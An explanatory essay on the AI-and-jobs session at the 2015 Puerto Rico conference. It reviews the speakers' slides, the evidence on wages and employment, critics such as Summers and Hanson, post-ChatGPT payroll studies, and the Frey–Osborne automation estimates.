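# The economics session on AI and jobs at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

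## What the session was and what record of it survives

"Optimizing the economic impact of AI" was a three-hour session on artificial intelligence and jobs, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the afternoon of Saturday, January 3, 2015. It was part of the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies toward benefit and away from large-scale harm. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford gave talks. The program then listed Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Robin Hanson and Scott Phoenix for a panel discussion. The session's subject was an old worry in economics, that machines might take over work faster than people can find other work. It had become topical again because software had begun to drive cars, translate texts and sort legal documents.

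The full conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges," ran from January 2 to 5. Ariel Conn (2015), in *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, put the attendance at about 80. An eleven-member scientific committee planned the meeting, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the web page with the full program. The committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, and senior researchers from Google, Microsoft and several universities. Brynjolfsson was its only economist. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge provided money and organizational help.

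The conference had four themes: the economics of AI, the law and ethics of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future of AI. Each theme had a review talk on the Saturday morning and a three-hour session later. The session on the long-term future covered the "intelligence explosion," a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines.

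That last theme has influenced how people remember the meeting. Conn recalled that few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety beforehand, and that by the end essentially everyone present had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial." As the conference closed, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for such research. The institute's January notice was headed *AI conference* (2015). The program page, dated October, uses "AI safety conference," as does Open Philanthropy, a funder that sent people to San Juan.

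Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was the institute's president, explained at the time why the organizers invited economists. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed the "classic questions" the institute was exploring with economists, lawyers and others. The first was what happens to humans if machines gradually replace them on the job market. The next two were whether machines will outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks and what follows if they do. On this view, the long-term question first arises in the labor market.

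A less solemn explanation comes from Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), about the sequel that the institute held that year at Asilomar, California. The blogger, who attended, joked that researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players and had merely happened to be nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence. In other words, topics like jobs gave them a respectable excuse to attend. That may be partly true of 2017, but it is weak evidence about San Juan, where an economist helped to plan the meeting and economics got as many hours as the intelligence explosion did.

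### The session and the seven people in it

The session's question in the program was what steps people could already take to make it as likely as possible that AI would yield its "economic bounty," and to keep "unwanted side-effects on the labor market" small. This wording more or less assumes the bounty, treats harm to workers as a side-effect, and goes straight to remedies. Brynjolfsson (2015) also used "bounty" as a heading for the gains from digital technology in *AI and Economics*, the overview talk he gave that morning.

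Sessions at the conference typically opened with a few 20-minute talks. Panelists who had not given a talk then made brief introductory remarks, and a general discussion followed. If the three-hour economics session followed this format with three talks, about two hours went to the panel.

The positions in the table come from *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies for the conference.

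| Participant | Part in the session | Position in January 2015 | Public record from San Juan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew McAfee | Speaker | Principal research scientist at MIT; co-founder of its Initiative on the Digital Economy | Slides |
| James Manyika | Speaker | Director of the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's economics research arm | Slides |
| Michael Osborne | Speaker | Associate professor of machine learning, Oxford | Slides |
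| Erik Brynjolfsson | Panelist | Professor at the MIT Sloan School; director of the Initiative on the Digital Economy | Slides of his morning talk |
| Ajay Agrawal | Panelist | Professor of entrepreneurship, University of Toronto; founder of the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups | None |
| Robin Hanson | Panelist | Associate professor of economics, George Mason University; research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | None |
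| Scott Phoenix | Panelist | Co-founder of the AI company Vicarious | None |

Some of the seven participants drew on the same work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had just written a bestseller together, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), and their slides overlap. Manyika used their term "the Great Decoupling", which describes US productivity and output continuing to rise while median income and employment lag behind. Osborne, a computer scientist, presented joint work with the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey on which occupations machines could perform. Hanson was known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Phoenix was the only participant who had co-founded an AI company, and none of the seven came from a trade union or a labor ministry.

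### What survives

The organizers kept journalists out and ran the meeting under Chatham House Rules, which ordinarily let participants repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who said it. The institute's stricter version required a speaker's permission before their talks or statements could be shared outside the room.

Permission to share the talks came quickly. Jesse Galef (2015) reported in *AI Conference*, a notice the institute published six days after the meeting ended, that most of the speakers had already posted their talks. The economics session is the only one of the four for which the program page links slides from every speaker, three in all. The page also links Brynjolfsson's morning slides.

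Slides show what a speaker prepared but leave out most of the reasoning. In *A Wicked Flip?*, McAfee showed the same list of five policies on seven consecutive slides, presumably discussing the items one at a time. Only one of the seven adds anything to the list, and that is a citation. The slides therefore show which policies he favored that afternoon, but almost nothing about how he argued for them or what objections he expected. In *Can technology and productivity save the day?*, Manyika used "extracts" of existing McKinsey research, which makes his figures easier to trace but doesn't show what he added aloud.

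No recording or transcript of the talks or panel appears to be public. The program page doesn't link to video of any session.

The recordings that do exist come from the Asilomar conference two years later, which is easily confused with the one in Puerto Rico. Conn (2017), in *BAI Videos*, presented the films of the 2017 meeting. Brynjolfsson spoke on AI and the economy there too (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Erik Brynjolfsson*, 2017). The economist Jeffrey Sachs also gave a talk, and the description of his *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy* mentions the Puerto Rico conference in its first line, so it could be mistaken for a San Juan recording. The difference matters because opinion may have changed between the two meetings. According to Slate Star Codex, most of the economists at Asilomar seemed convinced that technological unemployment was "real, important, and happening already,"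 but it is unclear whether those in San Juan would have agreed.

The largest gap in the record is what Agrawal, Hanson and Phoenix said. They posted no slides, and no public source records anything they said in the session. The format called for each to make opening remarks, so they very probably spoke. All three have set out their views elsewhere, but what they wrote in other years tells us little about how the discussion went. The speakers' talks also tell us little about the discussion that followed, and no one outside the room can say whether Osborne and McAfee disagreed or whether Hanson challenged them both.

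### Technological unemployment, complements and substitutes

Near the start of his talk, McAfee showed a 1930 passage by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes wrote that readers would soon hear often of a "new disease" called technological unemployment. He defined it as unemployment caused by the discovery of ways to save labor "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour."

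The definition compares how fast machines make jobs unnecessary with how fast the economy creates new ones. Suppose that each year machines make 3 of every 100 jobs unnecessary. If the economy also creates 3 new jobs per 100, people change jobs but unemployment stays the same. If it creates only 2, the shortfall is 1 job per 100 each year, and after five years 5 more people in every 100 are out of work. So a list of tasks machines can now do, however long, is never enough to establish technological unemployment. That also requires knowing how fast new work appears, which is much harder to observe, let alone predict.

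It also follows that the condition can pass if the second speed catches up with the first, as Keynes thought it would. In the next sentence of his essay, he calls technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment." McAfee's slide stops just before that sentence, perhaps only because he wanted a definition, but a reader who knows only the slide will think Keynes was more pessimistic about machines than he was.

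Whether a new machine pushes people out of work depends on whether it complements them, making their labor more valuable, or substitutes for them, doing the work in their place. Brynjolfsson and Osborne both used translation as an example of what software could do. A translator who corrects a machine's rough draft might finish 30 pages a day instead of 10, so the software complements her by making each hour of her work more productive. But if a customer is content with the rough draft and doesn't hire her, the same software substitutes for her on that job.

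Technology that complements workers can still reduce the number of jobs. Ten translators who each translate 10 pages a day produce 100 pages. If machines raise each translator's output to 30 pages, four translators can more than cover the same work. All ten stay busy only if cheaper translation raises demand to about 300 pages a day. In this case, Keynes's second speed is the growth of demand for what people and machines make together.

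In his morning slides, Brynjolfsson gave a reason why AI might differ from earlier machines on this point. He argued that changing the physical world takes a power system to move or transform things and a control system to decide where and how. The steam engine and its successors supplied power. People still had to supply control, which became more valuable as there was more power to direct, so these machines were "mostly a complement to humans." Computers and machine intelligence supply control, which had been the human part. For them, Brynjolfsson wrote "Complement or substitute?" and left the question open.

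### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI threatens jobs may mean that it will leave most people without work, that it will lower many people's pay or the share of income that goes to workers, or that it will force many people to change jobs. Each of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job to software and finds a lower-paid one in a shop is still employed but earns less. If she retrains and ends up earning more, she has had to change jobs, but her pay has not fallen.

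The claim about income needs to be split again, because workers' pay and the labor share can move in opposite directions. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. If national income grows from 100 to 150 and workers' pay grows from 65 to 90, their pay has risen by more than a third, but their share has fallen from 65 percent to 60.

None of the four sets of slides contains a statement that AI will leave most people without work. The closest is a passage from Keynes in McAfee's slides, which defines technological unemployment but doesn't estimate how many people it would affect. The phrase "robots taking our jobs" appears in Manyika's slides, on a page of other people's technology predictions that also has particle-level teleportation beginning by 2025. Manyika was showing how many such lists there were, not endorsing the prediction.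 In *The Future of Employment*, Osborne and Frey estimated which jobs machines could technically do, not how many jobs would disappear. They also named kinds of work that people would keep, and predicted that high-skilled jobs would be "relatively resistant."

The claim about income gets the most emphasis in the slides. Brynjolfsson wrote that digital progress enlarges the economic pie but that there is "no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit." Taken strictly, this is a statement about what could happen. He went further, dividing people into winners and losers by skill, by whether they own capital, and by whether they are superstars in their field, and he added that "millions of people are being left behind" by the digital technology of the day. The forecast about AI itself came from McAfee, who concluded that "absent intervention" its advances "seem likely" to increase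 the Great Decoupling. Because the Great Decoupling covers employment as well as income, his forecast also points slightly toward the claim about joblessness. Manyika treated the decoupling as a problem that would need "old and new solutions."

The slides contain surprisingly little about forced job changes. Manyika wrote that "the nature of work will change" and mentioned "work as a portfolio," presumably meaning several part-time sources of income instead of one employer. Brynjolfsson warned that skills were not keeping pace with technology. Osborne's subject implies that people in some occupations would have to move to others, but his slides include no estimate of how many would move, how soon, or what they would earn afterward.

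## Evidence from wages, employment and history

McAfee's forecast that AI would increase the Great Decoupling was an extrapolation from the past. He and Brynjolfsson argued that the US economy had kept growing while many workers stopped sharing in the growth, that technology was a major reason, and that AI would continue the trend. Critics mostly disputed their explanation of the trend, because statistics show fairly well what happened to pay and jobs but are much weaker evidence of why.

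McAfee opened with a chart of real wages and population in England from the 1280s to the 1860s, from the economic historian Gregory Clark. For most of that period, wages fell when the population grew, because more people had to live off the same land. In the nineteenth century, wages and population rose together. The title "A Wicked Flip?" presumably referred to the possibility that technology would soon reverse this improvement.

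### Four lines that drifted apart

The Great Decoupling chart tracks four US measures from 1947 to 2012. Labor productivity and real GDP per capita kept climbing, while private employment and median family income lagged. Each measure starts at 100, so a value of 300 means it has tripled.

Part of the gap is rising inequality. GDP per capita is a mean, whereas median income is what the family in the middle gets. If five families have incomes of 20, 30, 50, 80 and 120 thousand dollars, their mean income is 60 thousand and their median is 50 thousand. If the richest family's income then rises to 220 thousand, the mean rises to 80 thousand and the median stays the same. The two measures diverge in the same way whether the extra income comes from owning robots, a patent or a bank.

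The employment line is harder to interpret. It shows the number of jobs, which depends not only on employers' demand for labor but also on how many people are of working age and how many of them are studying or retired. If each worker produces twice as much and the number of people who want jobs doesn't change, productivity will grow faster than employment without anyone being worse off. The series also ends in 2012, when the US was still recovering from the deep recession of 2007 to 2009.

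McAfee evidently saw that the chart needed an explanation, because he followed it with slides headed "Technology-driven" and "Global."

### McAfee's case for technology as the cause

McAfee first broke wages down by education, using a chart by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. The chart tracks weekly pay from 1963 to 2008 for American men who worked full-time all year, in five groups from high school dropouts to men with graduate degrees. Acemoglu and Autor corrected for inflation and for changes in the make-up of each group. The best-educated men pulled far ahead of the least educated.

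This is consistent with computers making educated workers more valuable. But pay also depends on the number of graduates, unions, the minimum wage and competition from imports, and the wage chart cannot separate these effects. It also leaves out women, part-time workers and men who were out of work for part of the year, so it misses many people whom machines might have displaced.

Better evidence came from a 2013 paper by Autor and the economist David Dorn, which McAfee quoted twice. They argued that computers take over routine work, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, because it follows "precise, well-defined procedures" that a programmer can write down. Many of these jobs were in the middle of the pay scale. Lower-paid work such as cleaning rooms or looking after children is hard to program, and so is higher-paid work such as managing a company. The result is job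 polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid employment grows while middle-paid employment shrinks.

Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing local labor markets across the US. Places that started with more routine work adopted computers faster and saw more growth in low-paid service jobs. They also checked rival explanations, including the decline of manufacturing, offshoring and low-skill immigration, and wrote that none "appears central to our findings." Their study is the strongest evidence in either talk that technology was a cause.

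However, the evidence on polarization comes from computers that followed written rules, and Brynjolfsson stressed that morning how far machines had moved beyond them. According to his slides, people in 2004 regarded mobility, language and unstructured problem solving as uniquely human abilities, and ten years later machines were making progress in all three. If he was right, AI might threaten different workers than earlier computers did, and the history of polarization would be a poor guide to who would lose next.

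For the "Global" part of his case, McAfee quoted the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found in 2013 that the labor share had fallen since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. A cause confined to one country, such as a change in American labor law, could hardly explain that. Karabarbounis and Neiman argued that firms had shifted from labor to capital because computers had made investment goods cheaper relative to other goods.

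Cheaper machines can explain the fall in the labor share only if firms replace workers with machines quite readily, and economists disagree about whether they do. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labor and $40 on 40 machines, and the price of a machine then falls by a quarter. If the firm keeps the same workers and machines, it spends only $30 on machines, and labor's share of its costs rises from 60 percent to 67. If it instead buys 60 machines for $45 and cuts its spending on labor to $55, labor's share falls to 55 percent. Even Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed only about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, in the sentence after the passage that McAfee quoted.

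### Brynjolfsson's winners and losers

Brynjolfsson began his talk by showing what computers had learned to do, including a chart of how IBM's Watson program had improved at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* between 2006 and 2010. He then asked what this meant for the economy, and answered with his three sets of winners and losers.

High-skilled workers gain relative to low-skilled and middle-skilled ones. In San Juan in January, Brynjolfsson titled his slide on this "Skill Disparities." Six weeks later, in February, he and McAfee titled the corresponding slide "Skill Biased Technical Change," economists' term for technology that raises the demand for skilled workers more than for others. The later title adds a cause to the pattern in the data that the earlier one described.

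As evidence that owners of capital gain relative to workers, Brynjolfsson plotted US corporate profits after tax, as a percentage of GDP, against the labor share outside farming from 1947 to 2013. Profits had risen and the labor share had fallen. The axis for the labor share runs only from 96 to 120, with the 2009 level set at 100, which makes the fall look steeper than on an axis starting at zero. More importantly, the chart would look the same whether profits rose because machines did more of the work or because firms faced less competition and weaker unions.

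Superstars gain relative to everyone else in their field. The slides illustrate this with columns of zeros and ones, presumably because anyone can copy digital goods at almost no cost, so the best product can serve a whole market and the second-best may sell very little. The mechanism is plausible, but the slides have no figures on how much of the rise in inequality it explains.

### Hanson, Autor and Summers on the causes

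Hanson, who sat on the San Juan panel, expressed skepticism about such evidence a few months later in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015), a review of a book by the software entrepreneur Martin Ford. Ford relied on many of the same trends as Brynjolfsson and McAfee. US median wages had stagnated since about 1970, and the labor share and the fraction of adults in work had fallen since about 2000. Hanson pointed out that economists could reasonably attribute these trends to demographics, regulation, workers' values, the way firms organize work, or technologies other than automation.

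Hanson added that in past eras more automation had gone together with less inequality, so any current link between automation and greater inequality might be temporary. He also said that the rate at which machines displaced jobs had held fairly steady through 70 years of dramatically falling computer prices. He wanted to see a record of that rate over time, and said that an unusually high and rising rate would be an omen worth noticing. Neither San Juan talk contained such a record.

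Brynjolfsson and McAfee met their critics in person at a forum in Washington on February 19, 2015. The agenda in The Hamilton Project's *The future of work in the age of the machine* (2015) lists "framing remarks" by the two, then a panel on jobs with Brynjolfsson, Autor and Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary. Their slides, *The Future of Work in the Machine Age* (2015), reused the Great Decoupling, the chart of profits and the labor share, and the three sets of winners and losers. The objections therefore apply almost equally to the San Juan session.

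The Roosevelt Institute blog post *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015), published the following day, records what Autor and Summers said. The blogger transcribed the remarks himself and was delighted with the critics. He thought Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered poorly but quoted none of their answers, so the post is a much better source for the objections than for the debate as a whole.

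Autor's doubts are awkward for McAfee because Autor co-authored both the wage chart and the polarization study. He said that graduates' wage advantage had stopped growing ten years earlier, that highly skilled workers were if anything moving into less skilled jobs, and that productivity was not growing very fast. He also thought people neglected how technology complements workers. When a job needs both information processing and creativity, making one cheaper raises the value of the other.

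Summers argued that technology should raise output per worker whether it complements workers or replaces them, but that the productivity statistics of the previous dozen years were "dismal."

Suppose ten workers produce 100 units each, and then machines let five of them produce all 1,000. If the other five find no work, output per worker doubles to 200. If they move to service jobs in which each produces 40, total output is 1,200 and output per worker rises only to 120. Mass joblessness caused by machines should therefore come with a productivity boom, but the US had no such boom and, by 2015, no mass joblessness. The milder explanation, that machines push people into worse jobs, fits better with slow productivity growth and with Autor's remark that much of the recent job growth had been in low-education, in-person services. But even then productivity should rise somewhat, so something else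 must have been holding it down.

Summers accepted that the benefits of technology might arrive late, but said that in that case technology could not already have caused much inequality and job loss. A shop doesn't dismiss its cashiers before the automatic checkouts work. While installing them, it needs both cashiers and installers, so employment should rise at first.

Summers also explained high profits differently. If they were a return on investment in productive machines, firms should be eager to borrow and buy more of them, which would push interest rates up, but real interest rates were at record lows. He concluded that much of what people call profit is "rent," meaning income from a protected position, such as a patent, rather than from investing. This weakens the chart of profits and labor share as evidence that machines were replacing workers. It weakens the idea of superstars less,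 since a company whose software has captured a whole market earns this kind of rent.

### Workers and horses

The most common reassurance about machines is that they have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet jobs and wages have grown. In 1983 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief responded to this argument by comparing workers with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave the figures in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 article for *Foreign Affairs*. The railroad and the telegraph took over some of the work of horses, but the number of horses and mules in the US still grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. After cars and tractors arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. An observer in 1900 could have cited decades of growth as proof that machines would not replace horses.

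The comparison shows that a long run of good outcomes doesn't guarantee the next one, but not that a bad outcome is likely for people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Leontief had missed important differences between people and horses. However, they did not rely on the usual argument that human wants are unlimited. Demand for transport also grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this didn't help horses because engines met the demand.

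Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on wants that only another person can satisfy. People go to a bar partly for the company and to a play partly to watch other people perform, and a good teacher or therapist forms a bond with the people they help. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected people to keep many practical advantages for at least a decade. No robot in 2015 could clear a table as well as a busboy, and people had far more common sense than computers and were better at coming up with useful new ideas in most fields.

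They did not know whether these two kinds of work would provide enough jobs in the long run. They saw "a real possibility" that human labor as a whole would become less relevant, as horse labor had. They also noted that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, which might protect their incomes but not their jobs. Ownership helps only those who own something, and they cited the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of any population generally holds little more than 5 percent of its wealth.

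### Payrolls and hiring since ChatGPT

The decade is now over, and economists can look for effects of AI itself. In one of the most detailed attempts, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson (now at Stanford), Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure," an estimate of how far language models could automate an occupation's tasks, and compared the groups' employment growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

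They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. This shortfall is the study's headline figure, and it is larger than the actual decline in their jobs. A year earlier it was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

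The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more as a complement to their work.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. In another comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for other reasons, or AI may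 be good at just what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment for graduates removes part of a real effect. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. In favor of that explanation, they noted that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that neither interest rates nor remote work would naturally explain why it was concentrated among the young and in automated tasks. Acemoglu, the co-author of McAfee's wage chart, is now the field's most prominent skeptic, according to Fortune (2026), and expects much smaller productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does.

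The results are mixed for the argument made in San Juan. They don't support a general decoupling of employment from output, and the adjustment has hardly affected base pay so far. The payroll records don't cover median family income or the labor share, so they leave the part of the argument about income largely untested. The results do suggest that a different group of workers may now be losing out. In McAfee's wage chart, the least educated men fell behind, whereas the jobs most exposed to language models are more likely to require a degree. Autor and Dorn's reasoning may still apply in a new form, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment declines among young workers in jobs that depend on "codified" knowledge, which can be written down and taught from textbooks.

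French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Among people aged 21 to 29, it had fallen 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap shrinks with age, as in the US.

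The French percentages are not comparable with the American 19 percent because they count new hires, while the American figure covers everyone employed. A firm that hires 30 young people a year and loses 30 can cut its hiring to 22 without shrinking if departures also fall to 22. Something like this may have happened in France. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending too, and that firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

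Statistics Canada was more doubtful in November 2026. MoneySense summarized its conclusion in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The French figures also leave room for other causes, because youth hiring fell even in the occupations least exposed to AI, where AI can explain little of the decline. The argument that AI is to blame depends on how much further hiring fell in the most exposed occupations.

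## Forecasts of which work machines could do

In San Juan, Osborne and Manyika tried to look ahead, and their worries were nearly opposite. Osborne asked how much of people's work could be taken over by machines, while Manyika asked where economic growth would come from once the workforce grew more slowly.

### Three human strengths and 702 occupations

In their slides, Osborne and Frey asked what humans were still good for as software took over more work, and answered "creativity, social intelligence and manipulation." By manipulation they meant handling objects, which is hardest for robots in unstructured surroundings. A company can design a warehouse for robots, and even put bar-code stickers on the floor so they can track their position, but homes are cluttered, full of irregular objects and not designed for wheeled machines.

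The slides summarize a method that Osborne and Frey described in full in their 2013 paper. They took nine measures of the three human strengths for each of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence.

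Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they then hand-labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could perform all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

To score the rest, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. Theirs, a Gaussian process classifier, assumes that occupations with similar values on the nine measures are about equally easy to automate. For each occupation it estimates a number *f*, which is high if the occupation resembles those labeled 1 and low if it resembles those labeled 0. It then converts *f* into the probability of computerisation, *p*:

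*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* is 0 and 0.94 when *f* is 2.75. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability close to 0.5, because the classifier has no similar examples to use. The classifier can also detect combinations of skills, such as when one skill matters only in jobs that demand a lot of another.

In the slides, tax preparers scored 0.99 and choreographers 0.00. Economists, several of whom were taking part in the session, scored 0.43.

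The classifier also scored the 70 labeled occupations, and its scores did not always match the experts' labels. The experts had given waiters a 0, but the classifier gave them 0.94. Judicial law clerks, who assist judges, had a label of 1 but scored 0.41, almost the same as the judges. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the scores in the paper's appendix contradict six of the 70 labels.

Osborne and Frey wanted the program to be able to do this. The program treats each label as a measurement that may be wrong, so the pattern in the other labels can outweigh that label. According to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a report on the research's influence, American restaurants' use of tablets for ordering has "somewhat borne out" the score for waiters. Osborne and Frey (2018) went further in *Automation and the future of work*,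 writing that the opening of a restaurant chain without waiters had proved the algorithm right. But one chain shows only that some restaurants can do without waiters. The experts may have been right about most other restaurants, and the nine measures may miss something that waiters do.

In his slides, Osborne also described a check on the method. The researchers trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 labeled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other 35, and repeated this with 100 random splits. According to the paper, when comparing an occupation labeled 1 with one labeled 0 from the half it had not seen, the classifier gave the first a higher score about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Osborne concluded that the results did not depend much on which 70 occupations the group had chosen.

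### What the 47 percent counts

Osborne and Frey called an occupation high-risk if it scored above 0.7 and low-risk if it scored below 0.3. High-risk occupations made up 47 percent of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million jobs. Medium-risk occupations made up 19 percent and low-risk occupations 33 percent. Because Osborne and Frey classified whole occupations, the 47 percent includes every retail salesperson (0.92) but no housekeeping cleaners (0.69).

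A high score means machines could probably do the work, but employers may not use them. A restaurant owner will compare the price of a machine with a waiter's wages. Regulators or an unwilling public can hold back a machine that works, such as a driverless car. Osborne and Frey named these obstacles and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

They also left out new jobs, because they looked only at the mix of jobs in 2010. The 47 percent does not measure either of the speeds Keynes compared, how fast machines eliminate jobs and how fast new ones are created. Osborne and Frey pointed out in 2018 that agriculture employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Someone estimating in 1900 how many jobs machines could take over might have reached a similar figure and been right, but most of the farmworkers'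 descendants found other work.

Many readers nevertheless took the figure as a forecast of mass job losses. Osborne and Frey protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it did not address the pace of automation. Their objection is only partly fair to those readers, because they had written in the paper that the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two," and that one could read the scores as a rough timeline. Frey also told the New Statesman that he was confident the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there."

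### Disputed labels and lower estimates

In his April 2015 review of Ford's book, Hanson objected that the 47 percent came mainly from subjective labels, for which Osborne and Frey gave almost no justification. He wrote that they had labeled 30 occupations automatable and 40 not. The paper's appendix lists 37 and 33, but the miscount doesn't weaken his objection, because the classifier's only information about automatability comes from the labels. If the experts had overrated machines at every kind of office work, the classifier would have learned the mistake from half of the labels and its predictions would have matched the other half, so the test with 100 splits can't detect an error that the experts made consistently. The test also used only occupations they felt sure about, which are probably the easiest to classify.

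In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found it hard to see how the experts could label accountants and auditors fully automatable, since the job includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. They also objected to the condition that enough data was available, because it assumes that the information has already been gathered, which is a large part of many skilled jobs.

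They then used US employment data by occupation from 2013 to 2018 to check whether high-scoring occupations had done worse than others. This was a fairer test than asking whether 47 percent of jobs had vanished. Once they accounted for whether an occupation's work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive, the scores added no explanatory power beyond that of the older theory of routine work. But five years is a short test for a forecast of "a decade or two," and these five ended before language models came into wide use.

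Other economists kept the 70 labels but replaced the rest of the method. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) accounted for differences in the tasks that people in the same occupation do. If 80 of an occupation's 100 workers spend much of the day advising customers, a task-based method might count only the other 20 as high-risk, whereas Osborne and Frey would count either all 100 or none. Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria. A later OECD study put the share at 14 percent.

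Osborne and Frey had good answers to some of this. They pointed out that the 9 percent estimate uses workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate appears safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain the gap between estimates of 14 and 47 percent, and said the OECD had published no data showing that they do. They also argued that employers simplify work to suit machines. Farm laborers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

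Their remaining argument, that their model predicted unseen labels more accurately than the OECD's, is weaker. Hanson disputes the labels themselves, as do Coelli and Borland, and a model can predict labels accurately even if the labels are wrong about what machines can do.

Part of the gap may come from counting jobs above a threshold. Suppose two models each score ten jobs, with an average of 0.5. A model that gives five jobs 0.9 and the other five 0.1 puts half of them in the high-risk group, while a model that gives every job 0.5 puts none there. Osborne and Frey's scores cluster near 0 and 1. In the OECD study, the median job had a 48 percent probability of automation, so many jobs fell short of the high-risk group but still had a substantial chance of automation. The two headline figures therefore overstate how much the studies disagree.

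McKinsey's later research also shows how much estimates depend on whether researchers count whole occupations or the activities within them. According to the University of Oxford, McKinsey concluded that machines could fully automate only 5 percent of occupations but could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of jobs.

### Manyika's trillions and the shortage of workers

Manyika counted work instead of jobs. One of his slides shows an estimate that automating knowledge work, such as clerical work, teaching, management and law, could be worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025. For each of five groups of knowledge workers, the estimate multiplies the amount of work that machines could do by the value of the additional productivity. In the largest group, which has 125 million workers, machines could do as much work as 50 to 65 million full-time workers. At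 $35,000 per full-time worker, that comes to roughly $1.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion. Across all five groups, machines could do as much work as 110 to 140 million full-time workers.

This doesn't mean that 110 million people would lose their jobs. If software takes over half the tasks of two secretaries, it does the work of one full-time secretary, but both may keep their jobs and spend the freed time on other things. The estimate depends on them using that time productively. If a machine does a secretary's work and she sits idle, her employer may save her wages, but the economy produces no more.

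According to the notes on the slides, the figure is also a potential that McKinsey did not reduce for the chance that the technology would fail or that firms would adopt it slowly, and it includes consumer surplus, the benefit to customers who pay less than they would have been willing to pay. It is therefore not a forecast of GDP, and one cannot test it by looking for $5 trillion in the national accounts.

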